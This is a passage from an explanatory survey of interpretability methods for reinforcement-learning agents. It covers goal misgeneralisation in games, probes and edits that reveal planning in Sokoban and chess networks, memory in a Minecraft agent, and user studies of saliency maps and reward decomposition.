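Koch and colleagues found similar failures in other games, including one where even a saliency map of the actor would have been of little use. They trained an agent to find a yellow gem in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow star and a red gem. The agent went to the star, except when it got stuck in a corner. The gem's colour and shape occupy the same few pixels in training, so a saliency map could not show which of the two the agent was following. Later experiments with more than 1,000 agents in a simplified version of the game traced the choice to a single colour channel of the image. Repeating the training with a different random seed could also change the preference.

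In another game, an agent earned rewards by opening chests, each of which used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys. In a test with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless. It sometimes got stuck trying to reach the keys displayed in its inventory. Even if a saliency map made during training had highlighted the keys, it would not have shown that the agent would behave this way.

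Some later studies of CoinRun still rely on how the maps look. Pandev (2025), in *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, compared Grad-CAM and LRP maps for five agents, some of which received an extra reward for curiosity. The maps of one curious agent gradually settled on platform edges and collectible objects, while those of a DQN agent stayed diffuse. Pandev interprets this difference as a sign of better-developed attention. But the agents trained on only ten levels, which makes memorisation likely, and the agent with the most orderly maps was not among the two that earned the highest game rewards. Pandev did not test the agents with the coin moved, and a highlighted coin on these maps would be as ambiguous as it was on Hilton's.

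*Saliency as causality*, an unfinished and undated draft, also alters the agent, as the weight edits did. The researchers first trained a second neural network to imitate CoinRun, so they could trace gradients back through several steps of play instead of just one frame. In one example, a buzzsaw contributed to the agent's jump just before it happened. They then altered the agent so that whenever its internal activity moved in the direction associated with buzzsaws, it moved in the direction for boxes instead. Boxes are safe to land on, and the altered agent jumped onto buzzsaws much more often. The draft has placeholders where the statistics should be, so the size of the effect is unknown.

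Other researchers identify goals from behaviour alone. In one game in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), a mouse learns to find cheese in the corner of a maze. The researchers score the trained agents on reaching the cheese and, separately, on reaching the corner, which they never use as a reward in training. They also test the agents in mazes where the cheese is still in the corner. If an agent does well there and still goes to the corner after the cheese has moved, incompetence alone does not explain why it fails to get the cheese.

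*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes this further by assigning Elo ratings, as in chess, to features such as colours, based on how strongly agents pursue objects that have them. The resulting table shows how training on one feature affects the pursuit of another. The paper calls it a "cross-saliency matrix", although the scores come from the agents' behaviour and not from gradients. Training on one feature could make agents value another feature more or less, and agents trained on a wider range of features pursued more kinds of object.

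## Sokoban and Minecraft: plans and memory that one frame does not show

Sokoban usually requires planning ahead, whereas an agent can get through a CoinRun level by reacting to the hazards on the screen. In Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull a box, so a box pushed into a corner stays there and can make the level unsolvable. A typical solution takes about 30 moves, and the player may need to make one push to prepare for another many moves later.

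Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for such plans inside an agent of a type called DRC. The agent is model-free, meaning its designers gave it neither a simulator of the game nor a planning routine like Stockfish's search. Its network has three layers and runs through them three times, called ticks, before each move. Each layer has a memory of 32 numbers for each of the board's 64 squares, which it carries over between ticks and between moves. Bush and colleagues decided against saliency maps because interpreting them can be subjective, citing Atrey and colleagues.

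### Reading future pushes with a probe

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a network's internal activity to find out what information they can read from it. The network itself stays fixed. Here, a probe takes the 32 numbers g that a layer holds for one square and computes a score for each possible answer k:

lₖ = wₖ · g, and the answer with the highest score wins.

With five answers and 32 weights for each, the probe has only 160 weights, so it can't do much of the work itself. Bush and colleagues asked two questions about every square:

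- From which direction will the agent next step onto this square, if it ever does?
- In which direction will the agent next push a box off this square, if it ever does?

The correct answers depend on what the agent does later, so the researchers recorded 3,000 complete episodes to train the probes and 1,000 more to test them. A probe might guess the pushes from the positions of the boxes, so the researchers compared these probes with similar ones that received the board instead of the network's memory. The probes that received the memory did far better.

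The answers look like arrows when drawn over the board, and they usually join into routes from boxes to targets, with an occasional arrow missing. A saliency map could mark some of the same squares, for example if an experimenter turned each floor square into a wall and measured the effect. But it has only one score per square, so it would not show which way a box will move. The arrows show direction, but they don't show which box the agent will push first.

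The plans also changed as the agent had more time to compute. In 1,000 episodes, Bush and colleagues held the agent still for the first five steps, which gave it 15 extra ticks of computation. The longer it waited, the better the arrows matched its later moves. In individual levels, several routes grew at once, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. Sometimes a short route appeared but was blocked, and a longer one replaced it. During training, plans became readable at about the same time as the agent began to solve more levels when given extra time.

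### Why a readable plan might not be used

A probe can read information that the network never uses. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) gives the example of a network that adds three numbers, say 2, 3 and 4. One hidden unit holds 2 + 3 = 5, another holds 2 + 3 + 4 = 9, and the output copies the second unit. A probe can read 2 + 3 perfectly from the first unit, but changing that unit does not change the output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that in larger networks, such information may be left over from earlier processing.

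Probes can also miss information that affects a network's answer. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) describes this error and the opposite one in image networks that count objects. In the middle layers, replacing the activity in the parts of the network that represent the objects changed the answer, although probes could recover little about the count from those parts. In the last layer, probes recovered the count accurately from those parts, but replacing the activity there no longer changed the answer.

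Bush and colleagues therefore edited the plans. To make the network represent answer k at a square, they added the probe's weights for that answer to the memory there:

g′ = g + wₖ

They designed levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added "never" along the short route and the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. An edit succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route. They made 25 levels of each type and used eight rotated or mirrored versions of each. For comparison, they made the same edits with the weights of random, untrained probes.

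| Layer edited | Agent walks the long way | With random weights | Agent pushes the box the long way | With random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random edits to the agent's own route did surprisingly well. In layer 3, five random probes averaged 27.8% with a standard deviation of 37.9 points, so at least one must have succeeded in more than two-thirds of the levels. Perhaps disrupting the short route is often enough to send the agent down the only other route. The box result in layer 3, 80.6% against 4.1%, is the clearest evidence that the agent acts on the plan.

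In these levels, the edit changes the box's route even though the starting board is the same. A saliency map of the input could correctly highlight the box in both cases without showing where the agent was going to push it.

### Harder levels

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained a similar network and tested probes on hard levels from a standard collection. They edited one square at a time, making the smallest change that would raise the probe's score to a chosen level. The table compares how well each probe predicted the future, measured by an F1 score where 100 is perfect, with how often an edit changed the agent's behaviour as intended.

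| What the probe predicts | Prediction score | Successful edits, average | Successful edits, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box's next move | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the agent's next move from each square | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Which box the agent will move next | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Which target it will fill next | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The box probe predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps in advance, and editing its directions often changed the agent's behavior as intended. The agent-direction probe also predicted well, but editing with it had little effect. Without the edits, both probes would have looked like evidence of a plan that the agent uses.

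The best-case column counts an edit as successful if it could redirect the move in at least one of the three other directions without an obvious dead end. Taufeeque and colleagues introduced this measure because the network tended to resist pushes that would get a box stuck. When they stopped editing, the network usually formed a better plan and followed it.

Bush and colleagues succeeded far more often with the agent's own direction. But they edited several squares along a route, in levels they had designed with two workable routes. This difference between the studies is a good reason not to treat 98.8% as a general measure of control over the agent.

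The same network sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although each step reduces its reward. Most of these circles begin in the first five steps. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the plan was worse than usual when a circle began and improved faster than usual during it. When they made the agent wait for six steps at the start, about three-quarters of the early circles disappeared. They conclude that the agent usually circles to get more time to plan.

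This behaviour is especially hard to explain from a single frame. When the agent completes a circle, the board looks exactly as it did before, but the agent then does something else, so the difference must come from the network's memory.

### How the network builds a route

Much of the same team described the mechanism in more detail in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025). They inspected all 96 channels of the network's memory by hand. A channel is one of the 32 numbers that each layer holds for every square. They found that 59 channels hold parts of planned routes. Some, for example, are active wherever a box will later move right. Erasing what these 59 channels had stored cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% when the other 37 were erased.

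The network's weights extend a route a little further at each tick, forward from a box and backward from a target. Walls produce negative values, which can travel back along a route and erase it. If two routes compete at the same square, the stronger one suppresses the weaker. The researchers tested this account by multiplying the weights that extend routes by 1.4. This let the agent solve a 40-by-40 level, although it had trained only on 10-by-10 boards.

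The account also explains why the agent prefers short routes: a short route usually wins because it connects the box to the target sooner. Although training penalises every step, Taufeeque and colleagues found no record of route lengths in the route channels. They used this mechanism to make the agent choose the longer of two routes. Reading the arrows with a probe would only have revealed which route the agent chose, not why.

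They also argue that the earlier probes had found a "predictive, not causal representation", because the probes gave weight to channels that were only correlated with the plan. The results for the agent's own moves fit this claim, since editing the channels worked in 53.2% of cases and using the probe worked in 20.7%. For box moves, the figures were 86.3% and 82.5%, a difference within the margin of error.

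The studies disagree on whether the agent searches, meaning that it compares several plans before choosing one. Bush and colleagues saw a strong resemblance to a two-way search. The 2024 study found no sign that the network gives each plan a value, and concluded with low confidence that it does not search. The competition between routes found in 2025 supports Bush and colleagues because it is a mechanism for choosing between plans, but it works square by square and doesn't score complete plans.

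### Look-ahead in a chess network

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* reports similar experiments on Leela Chess Zero's network, without the search that normally accompanies it. The network learned by imitating the results of an earlier version's searches, so it is not a pure case of reinforcement learning. The researchers chose about 22,500 puzzles that the network solves and a weaker network doesn't.

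In one puzzle, White's knight moves to g6, a black pawn has to capture it, and a white rook moves to h4 with checkmate. The network holds separate activity for each square, so the researchers could test whether h4 already matters when the network chooses the knight move. They used a method called activation patching, in which they ran the network on a slightly altered board, copied the activity of one square in one layer, and pasted it into the run on the original board.

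Across all the puzzles, patching the square where the third move lands in layer 10 lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most sensitive other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the square where the first move lands, lowered the log odds by 0.55 on average, enough to reduce 50% to 37%. A SARFA map would not highlight an empty landing square such as h4.

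The researchers also found that one of about 1.5 million attention weights often carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's. Setting it to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. A probe predicted the third move's landing square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% when the network's weights were random.

These results cover difficult puzzles and a single line of play. Cruz (2025) extended them in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, finding information in the network about positions up to seven moves ahead and signs that it considers alternative lines. The amount of look-ahead varied greatly with the position.

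Even if researchers find a plan inside the network, the network may not follow it. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* examined 8,648 puzzles in which the network ranked the correct move first at some intermediate layer but not at the end. The look-ahead mechanism worked much as usual in these puzzles, and the network could find the rest of the winning line once given the first move. But the late layers shifted towards safer moves, and most of the correct moves involved a sacrifice. When the researchers altered the network's activity to give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the network solved 519 more with the same change but failed 129 that it had solved before.

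### When memory matters

The Sokoban agent's memory is unusually easy to read because it has the same layout as the board. The memory vector in the Atari agents of Greydanus and colleagues has no such layout, so the researchers could not blur one place at a time. Instead, they shrank the whole vector by 1% and measured how much the policy changed. In Pong and Breakout, it changed most just before the ball met the paddle, but the pattern was less clear in Space Invaders.

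They were cautious about this result. The policy might be most sensitive at that moment to disturbances of any kind, because a small error in the paddle's position then decides whether it hits the ball. Shrinking the network's encoding of the current frame by 1% as well would help to test this. If both curves peaked at the same moment, the peak would be weak evidence that memory in particular matters then. The measurement also gives only one number per frame, so it can't show what the agent remembers.

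*Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade* (2025) traces the influence of memory to particular moments. It uses gradients to estimate each past observation's share of the influence on a current decision, then averages these shares over many games.

### A Minecraft agent with six seconds of memory

*Interpretability in Action* (Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues, 2024) studied memory in VPT, a much larger agent that plays the building game Minecraft. VPT learned first from 70,000 hours of video of people playing, then through reinforcement learning. Its task is to make a diamond pickaxe, starting with nothing. When it succeeds, it takes 3 to 10 minutes, but its attention reaches back only 128 frames, or 6.4 seconds.

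The network's attention weights show which of those frames it draws on. It always attended to the last three or four frames and to certain earlier ones, such as those in which a block broke or a message about a new pickaxe appeared. Jucys and colleagues suggest that these earlier frames help the agent work out which stage of the task it has reached, but they call this speculative.

One of their tests shows why caution is sensible. They fed the agent the same frame 1,000 times, and one part of the attention mechanism still picked out every fourth frame. The frames were identical, so their content could not explain why it picked those ones.

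Other interventions showed that the agent needs its memory for at least most of the task. When the researchers reset the memory at every step, the agent barely reached a tree and chopped one log, and it never crafted anything. Memory is normally empty only at the start of an episode, so the agent may have failed partly because this state was unfamiliar. The researchers also replaced 128 frames with plain red while the agent was chopping a tree. Afterwards, the probability of attacking the tree returned to nearly 100% within a few frames, but the probabilities for moving the camera took much longer to recover. The tree was right in front of the agent, so the current frame was probably enough for it to choose to attack.

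They also switched off 8,192 attention outputs one at a time, in every frame of a 15-second recording. This changed the probability of attacking only when the agent was uncertain whether to attack. The result makes Greydanus and colleagues' doubt more plausible, because it shows an agent can be much more sensitive to disturbances at some moments than at others.

Jucys and colleagues suspected that the agent recognised trees by superficial cues, so they changed the game, replacing a tree's trunk with a villager in brown clothes penned in under the leaves. In about 30% of episodes, the agent punched the villager to death, which takes around 20 punches.

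The saliency maps gave only a partial hint of this mistake. They passed the weight-randomisation test, and when the agent was far from a tree, they were brighter on its leaves than on its trunk, which fits the mistake. But when the agent faced both a real tree and a "villager-tree", the maps were slightly brighter on the real tree, even though Jucys and colleagues report that the agent usually goes for the villager.

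A preliminary test blocked every attack unless the agent was at least 99% certain. This protected the villager but also left the agent stuck when it later tried to dig through grass.

### Guesses, labour and gaps

These methods reveal more than a saliency map, but they depend heavily on the researchers' prior ideas. Bush and colleagues had to guess that the agent plans in terms of individual squares before they could train a probe. In CoinRun, Hilton's team instead labelled patterns after finding them, then edited the weights to test the labels. The 2025 Sokoban study needed no probes, but someone had to look at every channel, and 21 of the 96 still have no label. Leela's network has 109 million parameters, compared with 1.29 million for the Sokoban network of Taufeeque and colleagues, and nobody has described its look-ahead in comparable detail. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) have begun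 to break its computation into simpler pathways in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, which includes a detailed case study.

Agents like VPT are slower to study because they pick their actions at random from a probability distribution. In one trial, Jucys and colleagues gave VPT enough logs to make a crafting table, but it dropped them and went looking for trees. They needed more than 500 further episodes to see this again. They also studied only one trained copy of the agent, and compare themselves to "a behavioral biology lab with a single rat". The Sokoban results are better supported in this respect, since Taufeeque and colleagues found the same main mechanisms in four other trained networks.

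AI systems can now do some of this work. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave a team of AI agents a trained Sokoban network and asked whether the network forms internal plans and how those plans guide its behaviour. Chung also co-wrote the original study. Without access to that study, the team recovered an average of 75.8% of its 11 main findings, as graded by another AI model. The team was better at finding information with probes than at interventions, and it missed the two-way planning. The question had already told the team to look for plans, which was a large part of what Bush and colleagues had to guess. Other AI systems given the same question recovered between 6% and 19% of the findings, apparently because they chose unsuitable things to probe for at the start.

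## Strategy games, Pac-Man and Crafter: what readers can predict from a map

Saliency maps are also meant for people who don't train probes or edit a network's weights, such as a driver who has to judge when a self-driving car might fail. If a map helps these people understand an agent, it should let them do something they otherwise couldn't, such as predict the agent's next move or describe its strategy. The students who compared Breakout agents and the players who solved chess puzzles had other tasks, so their results don't show whether maps help people predict an agent's moves or describe its strategy.

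Researchers measure what an explanation does for people in several ways:

- *Satisfaction* is whether people say that the explanation is clear, detailed or useful.
- *Appropriate trust* is whether people rely on an agent as much as its abilities justify, for example by choosing the better of two agents.
- *Understanding* is whether people can predict what the agent will do, or describe how it decides.

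Faithfulness differs from all of these because it concerns how the explanation relates to the network, not how it affects the reader. A person can be satisfied with a misleading map or learn nothing from an accurate one.

People can also understand a map without it helping them predict what the agent will do. In *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, people matched object maps to the right Pac-Man scenes fairly well, with an AUC of 0.81, but the maps helped them predict the program's next move no more than plain screenshots did.

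### A tank with four targets

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues ran a larger test with 124 people at Oregon State University, none of whom studied computer science or had taken a course in AI (*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, 2019). They analyzed the same experiment more fully in *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (2020).

In a small strategy game built for one study, the agent controls a tank in the middle of a map and must attack one of the map's four quarters each turn. It gains points for damaging enemies and loses points when it or its friends take damage. After destroying something, it moves to a new map with its remaining health.

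Some participants saw saliency maps. The researchers made these by altering one property of one object at a time, for example by turning a friend into an enemy or shifting an object's health by 30%, and measuring how much the agent's estimates changed. They told participants that the maps were "like where the eyeballs of the AI fall".

Others saw the results of *reward decomposition*. This method splits the reward into types, here six, such as damage to enemy forts and damage to friendly forts. A separate network learns a Q-value for each type c, and the agent acts on the sum:

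Q(s, a) = Σ_c Q_c(s, a).

A chart then shows one bar per reward type for each action. Suppose that attacking a large fort has bars of +100 for harm to enemies and −30 for harm to friends, while attacking a small fort has +80 and −5. The totals are 70 and 75, so the agent attacks the small fort. The bars show that it gives up 20 points from harming enemies to avoid losing 25 from harming friends. A saliency map of the total could show that the friends matter, but not that the agent expects to lose points by harming them.

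Participants were split into four groups of about 30: one saw the maps, one the bars, one both and one neither. They all worked through the same 14 decisions and then described the agent's method in their own words. Full marks required four ideas: the agent acts consistently, maximises its score, attacks enemies and not friends, and prefers large, healthy targets. Subtler points earned small bonuses, and errors led to deductions.

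| Comparison of description scores | p-value |
|---|---|
| Both explanations against neither | 0.005 |
| Everyone who saw reward bars against everyone who did not | 0.012 |
| Everyone who saw saliency maps against everyone who did not | 0.086 |

The published statistics imply that people with both explanations scored about 23 points higher, on a 100-point scale, than people with neither. This gain is substantial, but most of the evidence favours the bars, and neither explanation alone produced a significant improvement over no explanation.

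The participants' descriptions suggest the same. The agent had explored at random during training and so had learned to expect penalties for hitting friends, although once trained it avoided hitting them whenever it had another option. Only eight people noticed that it overestimated this risk, and all eight had seen the bars. The best result for the maps was that 10 of the 15 people who noticed the agent becoming reckless near death had seen them. About half of all participants saw maps, so chance alone would produce a split at least this favourable to maps about one time in seven.

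### Good descriptions, poor predictions

Before each decision, participants also clicked on the target they expected the agent to attack. They saw the explanation only afterwards, so it couldn't reveal the answer as a chess map might. It could help only if people learned something from it that applied to later decisions.

There was little sign that they did. No group's predictions improved over the 14 decisions, and the most accurate group varied from one decision to the next. At three decisions, the group with both explanations was the least accurate and the group with neither was the most accurate, although the group with both had written much better descriptions than the group with neither.

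Anderson and colleagues think that people with both explanations had too much to take in. The full interface had 24 bars, with five saliency maps for each. People using it ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times in the other three groups combined. People who saw bars also reported more mental effort than those who saw only maps. The comparison is imperfect because people with both explanations could see up to four rows of maps, while those with only maps saw one.

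A correct prediction can also come from a wrong idea of the agent. At the sixth decision, one participant who saw no explanations correctly predicted the target by picking the enemy with the lowest health. But the agent generally preferred healthy targets, and participants lost points if they described it as preferring weak ones. At the tenth and twelfth decisions, where the agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, no group did better than random guessing.

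The bars did seem to help people predict one kind of decision. The agent ignored enemy tanks unless there was no other enemy, and at all three decisions with an enemy tank, both groups that saw bars predicted better than both groups that didn't. The bars were well suited to reveal this because none of the six reward types concerned tanks. A map can show that the agent's estimates react little to a tank, but not what the agent would gain by attacking something else.

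Scoring each prediction as right or wrong may hide some learning. Suppose the agent's Q-values for the four targets are 10, 9.8, 3 and 1. A person who picks the second target has nearly understood the agent, but gets the same zero as a person who picks the fourth. *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems* (Koujalgi, Anderson and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposes giving partial credit according to the agent's own values or ranking of the actions. Partial credit matters more as the number of possible actions grows, because almost everyone then gets the exact action wrong.

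### Choosing which moments to show

An agent makes thousands of decisions in a game, so someone has to choose which ones to show people. Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021), in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, compared the effect of this choice with that of adding saliency maps. They trained three Pac-Man agents with different rewards. One received the ordinary game score, one was rewarded only for eating power pills, and one lost extra points when a ghost caught it.

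A *strategy summary* is a short video of selected moments from an agent's play. The selection method here, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, scores the importance of a state by how much the agent would expect to lose by taking its second choice:

I(s) = highest Q-value in s − second-highest Q-value in s.

A moment's importance is the difference between the Q-values of the two best moves. It is 6 at a junction where those values are 10 and 4, and 0.1 in an empty corridor where they are 10 and 9.9. To make a video, the program picks five important moments that don't look too similar and adds the ten steps before and after each one. For comparison, the researchers made other videos from randomly chosen moments, which mostly show what the agent does most often.

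They recruited 133 people online and showed each person one kind of video, with or without a green saliency map overlaid. The participants described each agent's strategy and picked up to three objects that mattered most to it. They then compared the agents in pairs and chose which one should play for them, earning a bonus if they picked the one that scored more points. The satisfaction ratings in the table are for the strategy task.

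| Video | Score for picking objects | Better agent chosen | Satisfaction (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random moments | 1.50 | 54% | 3.17 |
| Random moments with maps | 0.73 | 65% | 3.12 |
| Important moments | 2.50 | 70% | 3.63 |
| Important moments with maps | 2.55 | 71% | 3.52 |

Among people who saw no maps, those shown important moments did significantly better at both tasks than those shown random moments. The random-moments group chose the better agent barely more often than chance.

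The maps added little. When people saw important moments, their written descriptions of the strategies scored somewhat higher with maps (2.13) than without (1.50, p = 0.088). When they saw random moments, people with maps chose the better agent somewhat more often (p = 0.062). These two results are suggestive at most, because the study reports nine tests of whether maps helped, and about one of the nine would have a p-value below 0.1 by chance.

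With maps added to the random videos, people seemed to get better at choosing the better agent, but their score for picking objects halved. The researchers tested only for an improvement in that score and got p = 0.965. The same test for a decline would have given about 0.035, so the maps may well have misled people about which objects mattered. People's satisfaction hardly changed, so asking their opinions would not have revealed the problem.

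Participants' comments suggest some reasons. An agent whose map was bright in many places had not yet learned what was important, but several people in pilot studies thought it was good because it seemed to be considering more information. In the strategy task, fewer than a third of the explanations for answers mentioned the green highlighting, even among people who saw it. Participants with a background in AI seemed to get more from the maps, but each group had only four or five of them.

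Huber and colleagues also found a weakness in the maps themselves. They used a version of LRP that keeps only the strongest contributions, and tested it by scrambling the network's weights. The maps changed, but too little when the researchers scrambled the last layers. They concluded that the maps do not distinguish well between actions. Even a careful reader therefore could not have learned from the maps why Pac-Man went left rather than right.

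Reward decomposition may be a better addition to strategy summaries than saliency maps. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) combined HIGHLIGHTS videos with reward bars and asked people to rank an agent's priorities. Both methods had significant benefits in two user studies.

### Who decides what the right answer is?

In the Pac-Man study, two of the researchers who had trained the agents decided before the study began how to score people's descriptions of the agents' strategies. For the power-pill agent, people gained a point for picking Pac-Man or the power pills and lost one for anything else. The four main ideas used for scoring in the tank game were likewise the ones that the game's designers wanted the agent to follow.

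These answer keys are reasonable, but they partly measure whether people agree with the designers. A designer of CoinRun would probably have listed the coin as the most important object, so someone who realised that the agent just runs to the end of the level would have lost points.

In their later comparison of saliency methods for Atari agents, Huber and colleagues warn that user studies alone may measure only how convincing the maps look, not how well they match the agent's reasoning. The predictions in the tank game partly avoid this problem because they are checked against the agent's actual moves. But those predictions concern ordinary play, where agents with different goals can make the same moves.

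### Crafter: a language model as the reader

In *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026) test explanations by checking the predictions they imply about altered situations. Their benchmark, CRAFTER-XAI-Bench, uses Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game similar to Minecraft. They trained three agents with different preferences: one seeks diamonds, one hoards items, and one avoids attacking monsters.

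For each of 41 scenarios, a language model answers a question about an agent, such as "Why does the model collect wood?" It can use four tools:

- SHAP, an attribution method based on Shapley values, scores the features of the current situation.
- HIGHLIGHTS lists important moments from the current game.
- A counterfactual search looks for a small change that would alter the agent's choice.
- State editing lets the language model change the situation and see what the agent does.

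The same language model, now in a separate role as the reader, then derives five predictions from the explanation. For example, if the explanation is that the agent is collecting wood because it has none, the reader might propose adding six pieces of wood to the inventory and predict that the agent will walk away from the tree. The benchmark makes the change, runs the agent and checks the prediction. The faithfulness score is the share of correct predictions. The reader also rates how informative and how fluent the explanation is.

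| Source of the explanation | Faithfulness | Informativeness | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool outputs without a language model | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Language model without tools | 0.14 | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| Language model that uses tools freely | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Language model that plans, uses tools and writes a draft | 0.17 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| The same, then reflects on the draft | 0.18 | 0.84 | 0.96 |
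| The same, but tests the claims in the draft | 0.46 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

Kim and colleagues do not report a score for each tool, so the results don't show how much SHAP contributes by itself. The language model's explanations were barely more predictive with all four tools than with none. They became much more predictive only when the model split its draft into separate claims and tested them with state editing and the counterfactual search. Asking it to reflect on the draft had no such effect, so the improvement didn't come from rewriting.

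Some of the improvement may arise because these tests resemble the final evaluation. An explanation that reports what the agent did after an edit gives the reader a prediction that is likely to be right. In a separate experiment on tables of data, the researchers gave less weight to predictions that copied such an edit, but they describe no similar correction for Crafter. They also did not run a version that made the same number of extra queries without aiming them at particular claims.

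Fluency is a poor guide to whether an explanation is accurate. Without tools, the language model was given only the situation, the agent's chosen action and the relative Q-values of its top actions. It still wrote almost perfectly fluent explanations, but 86% of the predictions derived from them were wrong. The fluency ratings come from a language model rather than from users, but the same text could easily mislead people.

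Using a language model instead of people makes it easier to test many altered situations. A prediction is correct if it matches what the agent does. But the model gets SHAP's scores as part of a written explanation, so the test doesn't measure whether people can interpret a coloured map. The test also lacks the eight-minute limit that people in the tank study sometimes exceeded.

The score still depends on the reader's ability. When a smaller language model read the explanations, the best system's score fell from 0.46 to 0.28, although it remained the highest. A reader's existing knowledge can also matter. In the experiment on tables of data, which covered familiar subjects such as diabetes and loans, a language model without any tools scored highest, at 0.74, probably because it could guess what a sensible program would do.

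In the tank study, experience with strategy games correlated with better descriptions among people who saw no explanation (0.44) and those who saw only saliency maps (0.31), but not among those who saw reward bars. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested whether the verified explanations help people make better predictions. The tank study is a good reason to test this, because the people given the most information sometimes made the worst predictions.

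## Air traffic, driving and robots: saliency maps outside games

By 2026, researchers were drawing saliency maps for policies meant for air traffic control and driving. Misreading a map of a tank game does no harm, but an air traffic controller or a car maker's safety engineer who misreads one could do a great deal of harm. Some researchers offer the map as an explanation of what the agent is doing. Others use it to check what a model depends on, or feed it back into training, which doesn't require anyone to read it.

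### Six bars for an air traffic controller

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Assisting Air Traffic Controllers*, Mehmeti, Gigante and Venticinque (2025) trained a DQN agent to steer one aircraft across a simulated square of airspace, 40 nautical miles on each side. The aircraft starts at the top and must leave at the bottom without entering a circular no-fly zone in the middle. At each step the agent turns 5 degrees left, turns 5 degrees right or keeps its heading.

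The network receives six numbers instead of a picture: the aircraft's two coordinates, its distance from the target, its heading, and the two coordinates of the zone's centre. The saliency of each number is the plain gradient of the highest Q-value with respect to that number, shown in a bar chart.

Mehmeti and colleagues interpret the bars for one flight of 315 steps. Early on, the zone and the target both had substantial bars, which the researchers read as a balance between safety and progress. The zone's bars peaked between steps 150 and 200, as the aircraft passed it, and they infer that the agent had become more aware of the danger. The target's bar then became dominant. They conclude that the agent had turned its attention to the goal, and even that the pattern reflects "the agent's confidence in its trajectory".

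They did not test any of this, and no controllers took part. The zone's bars are especially doubtful, because the zone's coordinates are always (20, 20) in the set-up they describe. A unit in the first layer multiplies one of these coordinates by a weight w and adds a constant b, so only the total, 20w + b, affects how the network behaves. That total is 3 if w = 0.1 and b = 1, and also if w = 0 and b = 3. Two networks that differ only in this way would fly the aircraft identically, but one could have a large bar for the zone and the other none. The bar could still peak when the aircraft is near the zone, because the units that respond to the aircraft's position there may also have weights for the zone's coordinates.

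So the agent may simply have learned to stay out of the middle of the map. An easy test would be to move the zone a few miles and see whether the route moves with it.

The other bars have familiar problems. The distance to the target can be calculated from the aircraft's coordinates, so the network can use either, just as a Pong agent can use either the ball or the opponent's paddle. A controller who wants to know why the aircraft is turning left needs a map of the difference between the Q-values for "left" and "right", not of the highest Q-value.

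### Miles against degrees

Unlike pixels, these six inputs have different units. Suppose the highest Q-value changes by 3 for each nautical mile the aircraft moves sideways and by 0.5 for each degree it turns. The table shows the bars for this agent when the inputs are expressed in different units.

| Units of the inputs | Bar for position | Bar for heading |
|---|---|---|
| Nautical miles and degrees | 3 | 0.5 |
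| Kilometres and radians | 1.6 | 28.6 |
| Standard deviations (here 4 miles and 20 degrees) | 12 | 10 |

Position looks six times as important as heading in the first row, and heading looks about eighteen times as important as position in the second. Mehmeti and colleagues normalise the gradients, but dividing all the bars by the same number doesn't change these ratios.

The last row is the most sensible for a bar chart, since it compares typical changes in each input. Many reinforcement-learning programs already rescale their inputs this way, for reasons other than explanation. *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2020) describes the usual method, which is to subtract each input's mean and divide by its standard deviation. *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* (2018) explains that, without rescaling, if one input ranges from 90 to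 100 and another from −1 to 1, the same small change to a weight affects the action much more when it applies to the first input. Showing a bar per standard deviation would also set the bars for the no-fly zone's coordinates to 0, because those coordinates never vary.

Integrated gradients avoids the problem of units because it multiplies a gradient per mile by a number of miles. But it needs a baseline, and there is no obvious equivalent of a black screen. Setting all six numbers to 0 puts the aircraft in a corner of the map, 20 miles from its target, but gives its distance to the target as zero. *Q-value Path Decomposition for Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) also argues against using a straight line from the baseline to the input, since the states in an episode change step by step and don't shrink evenly towards zero.

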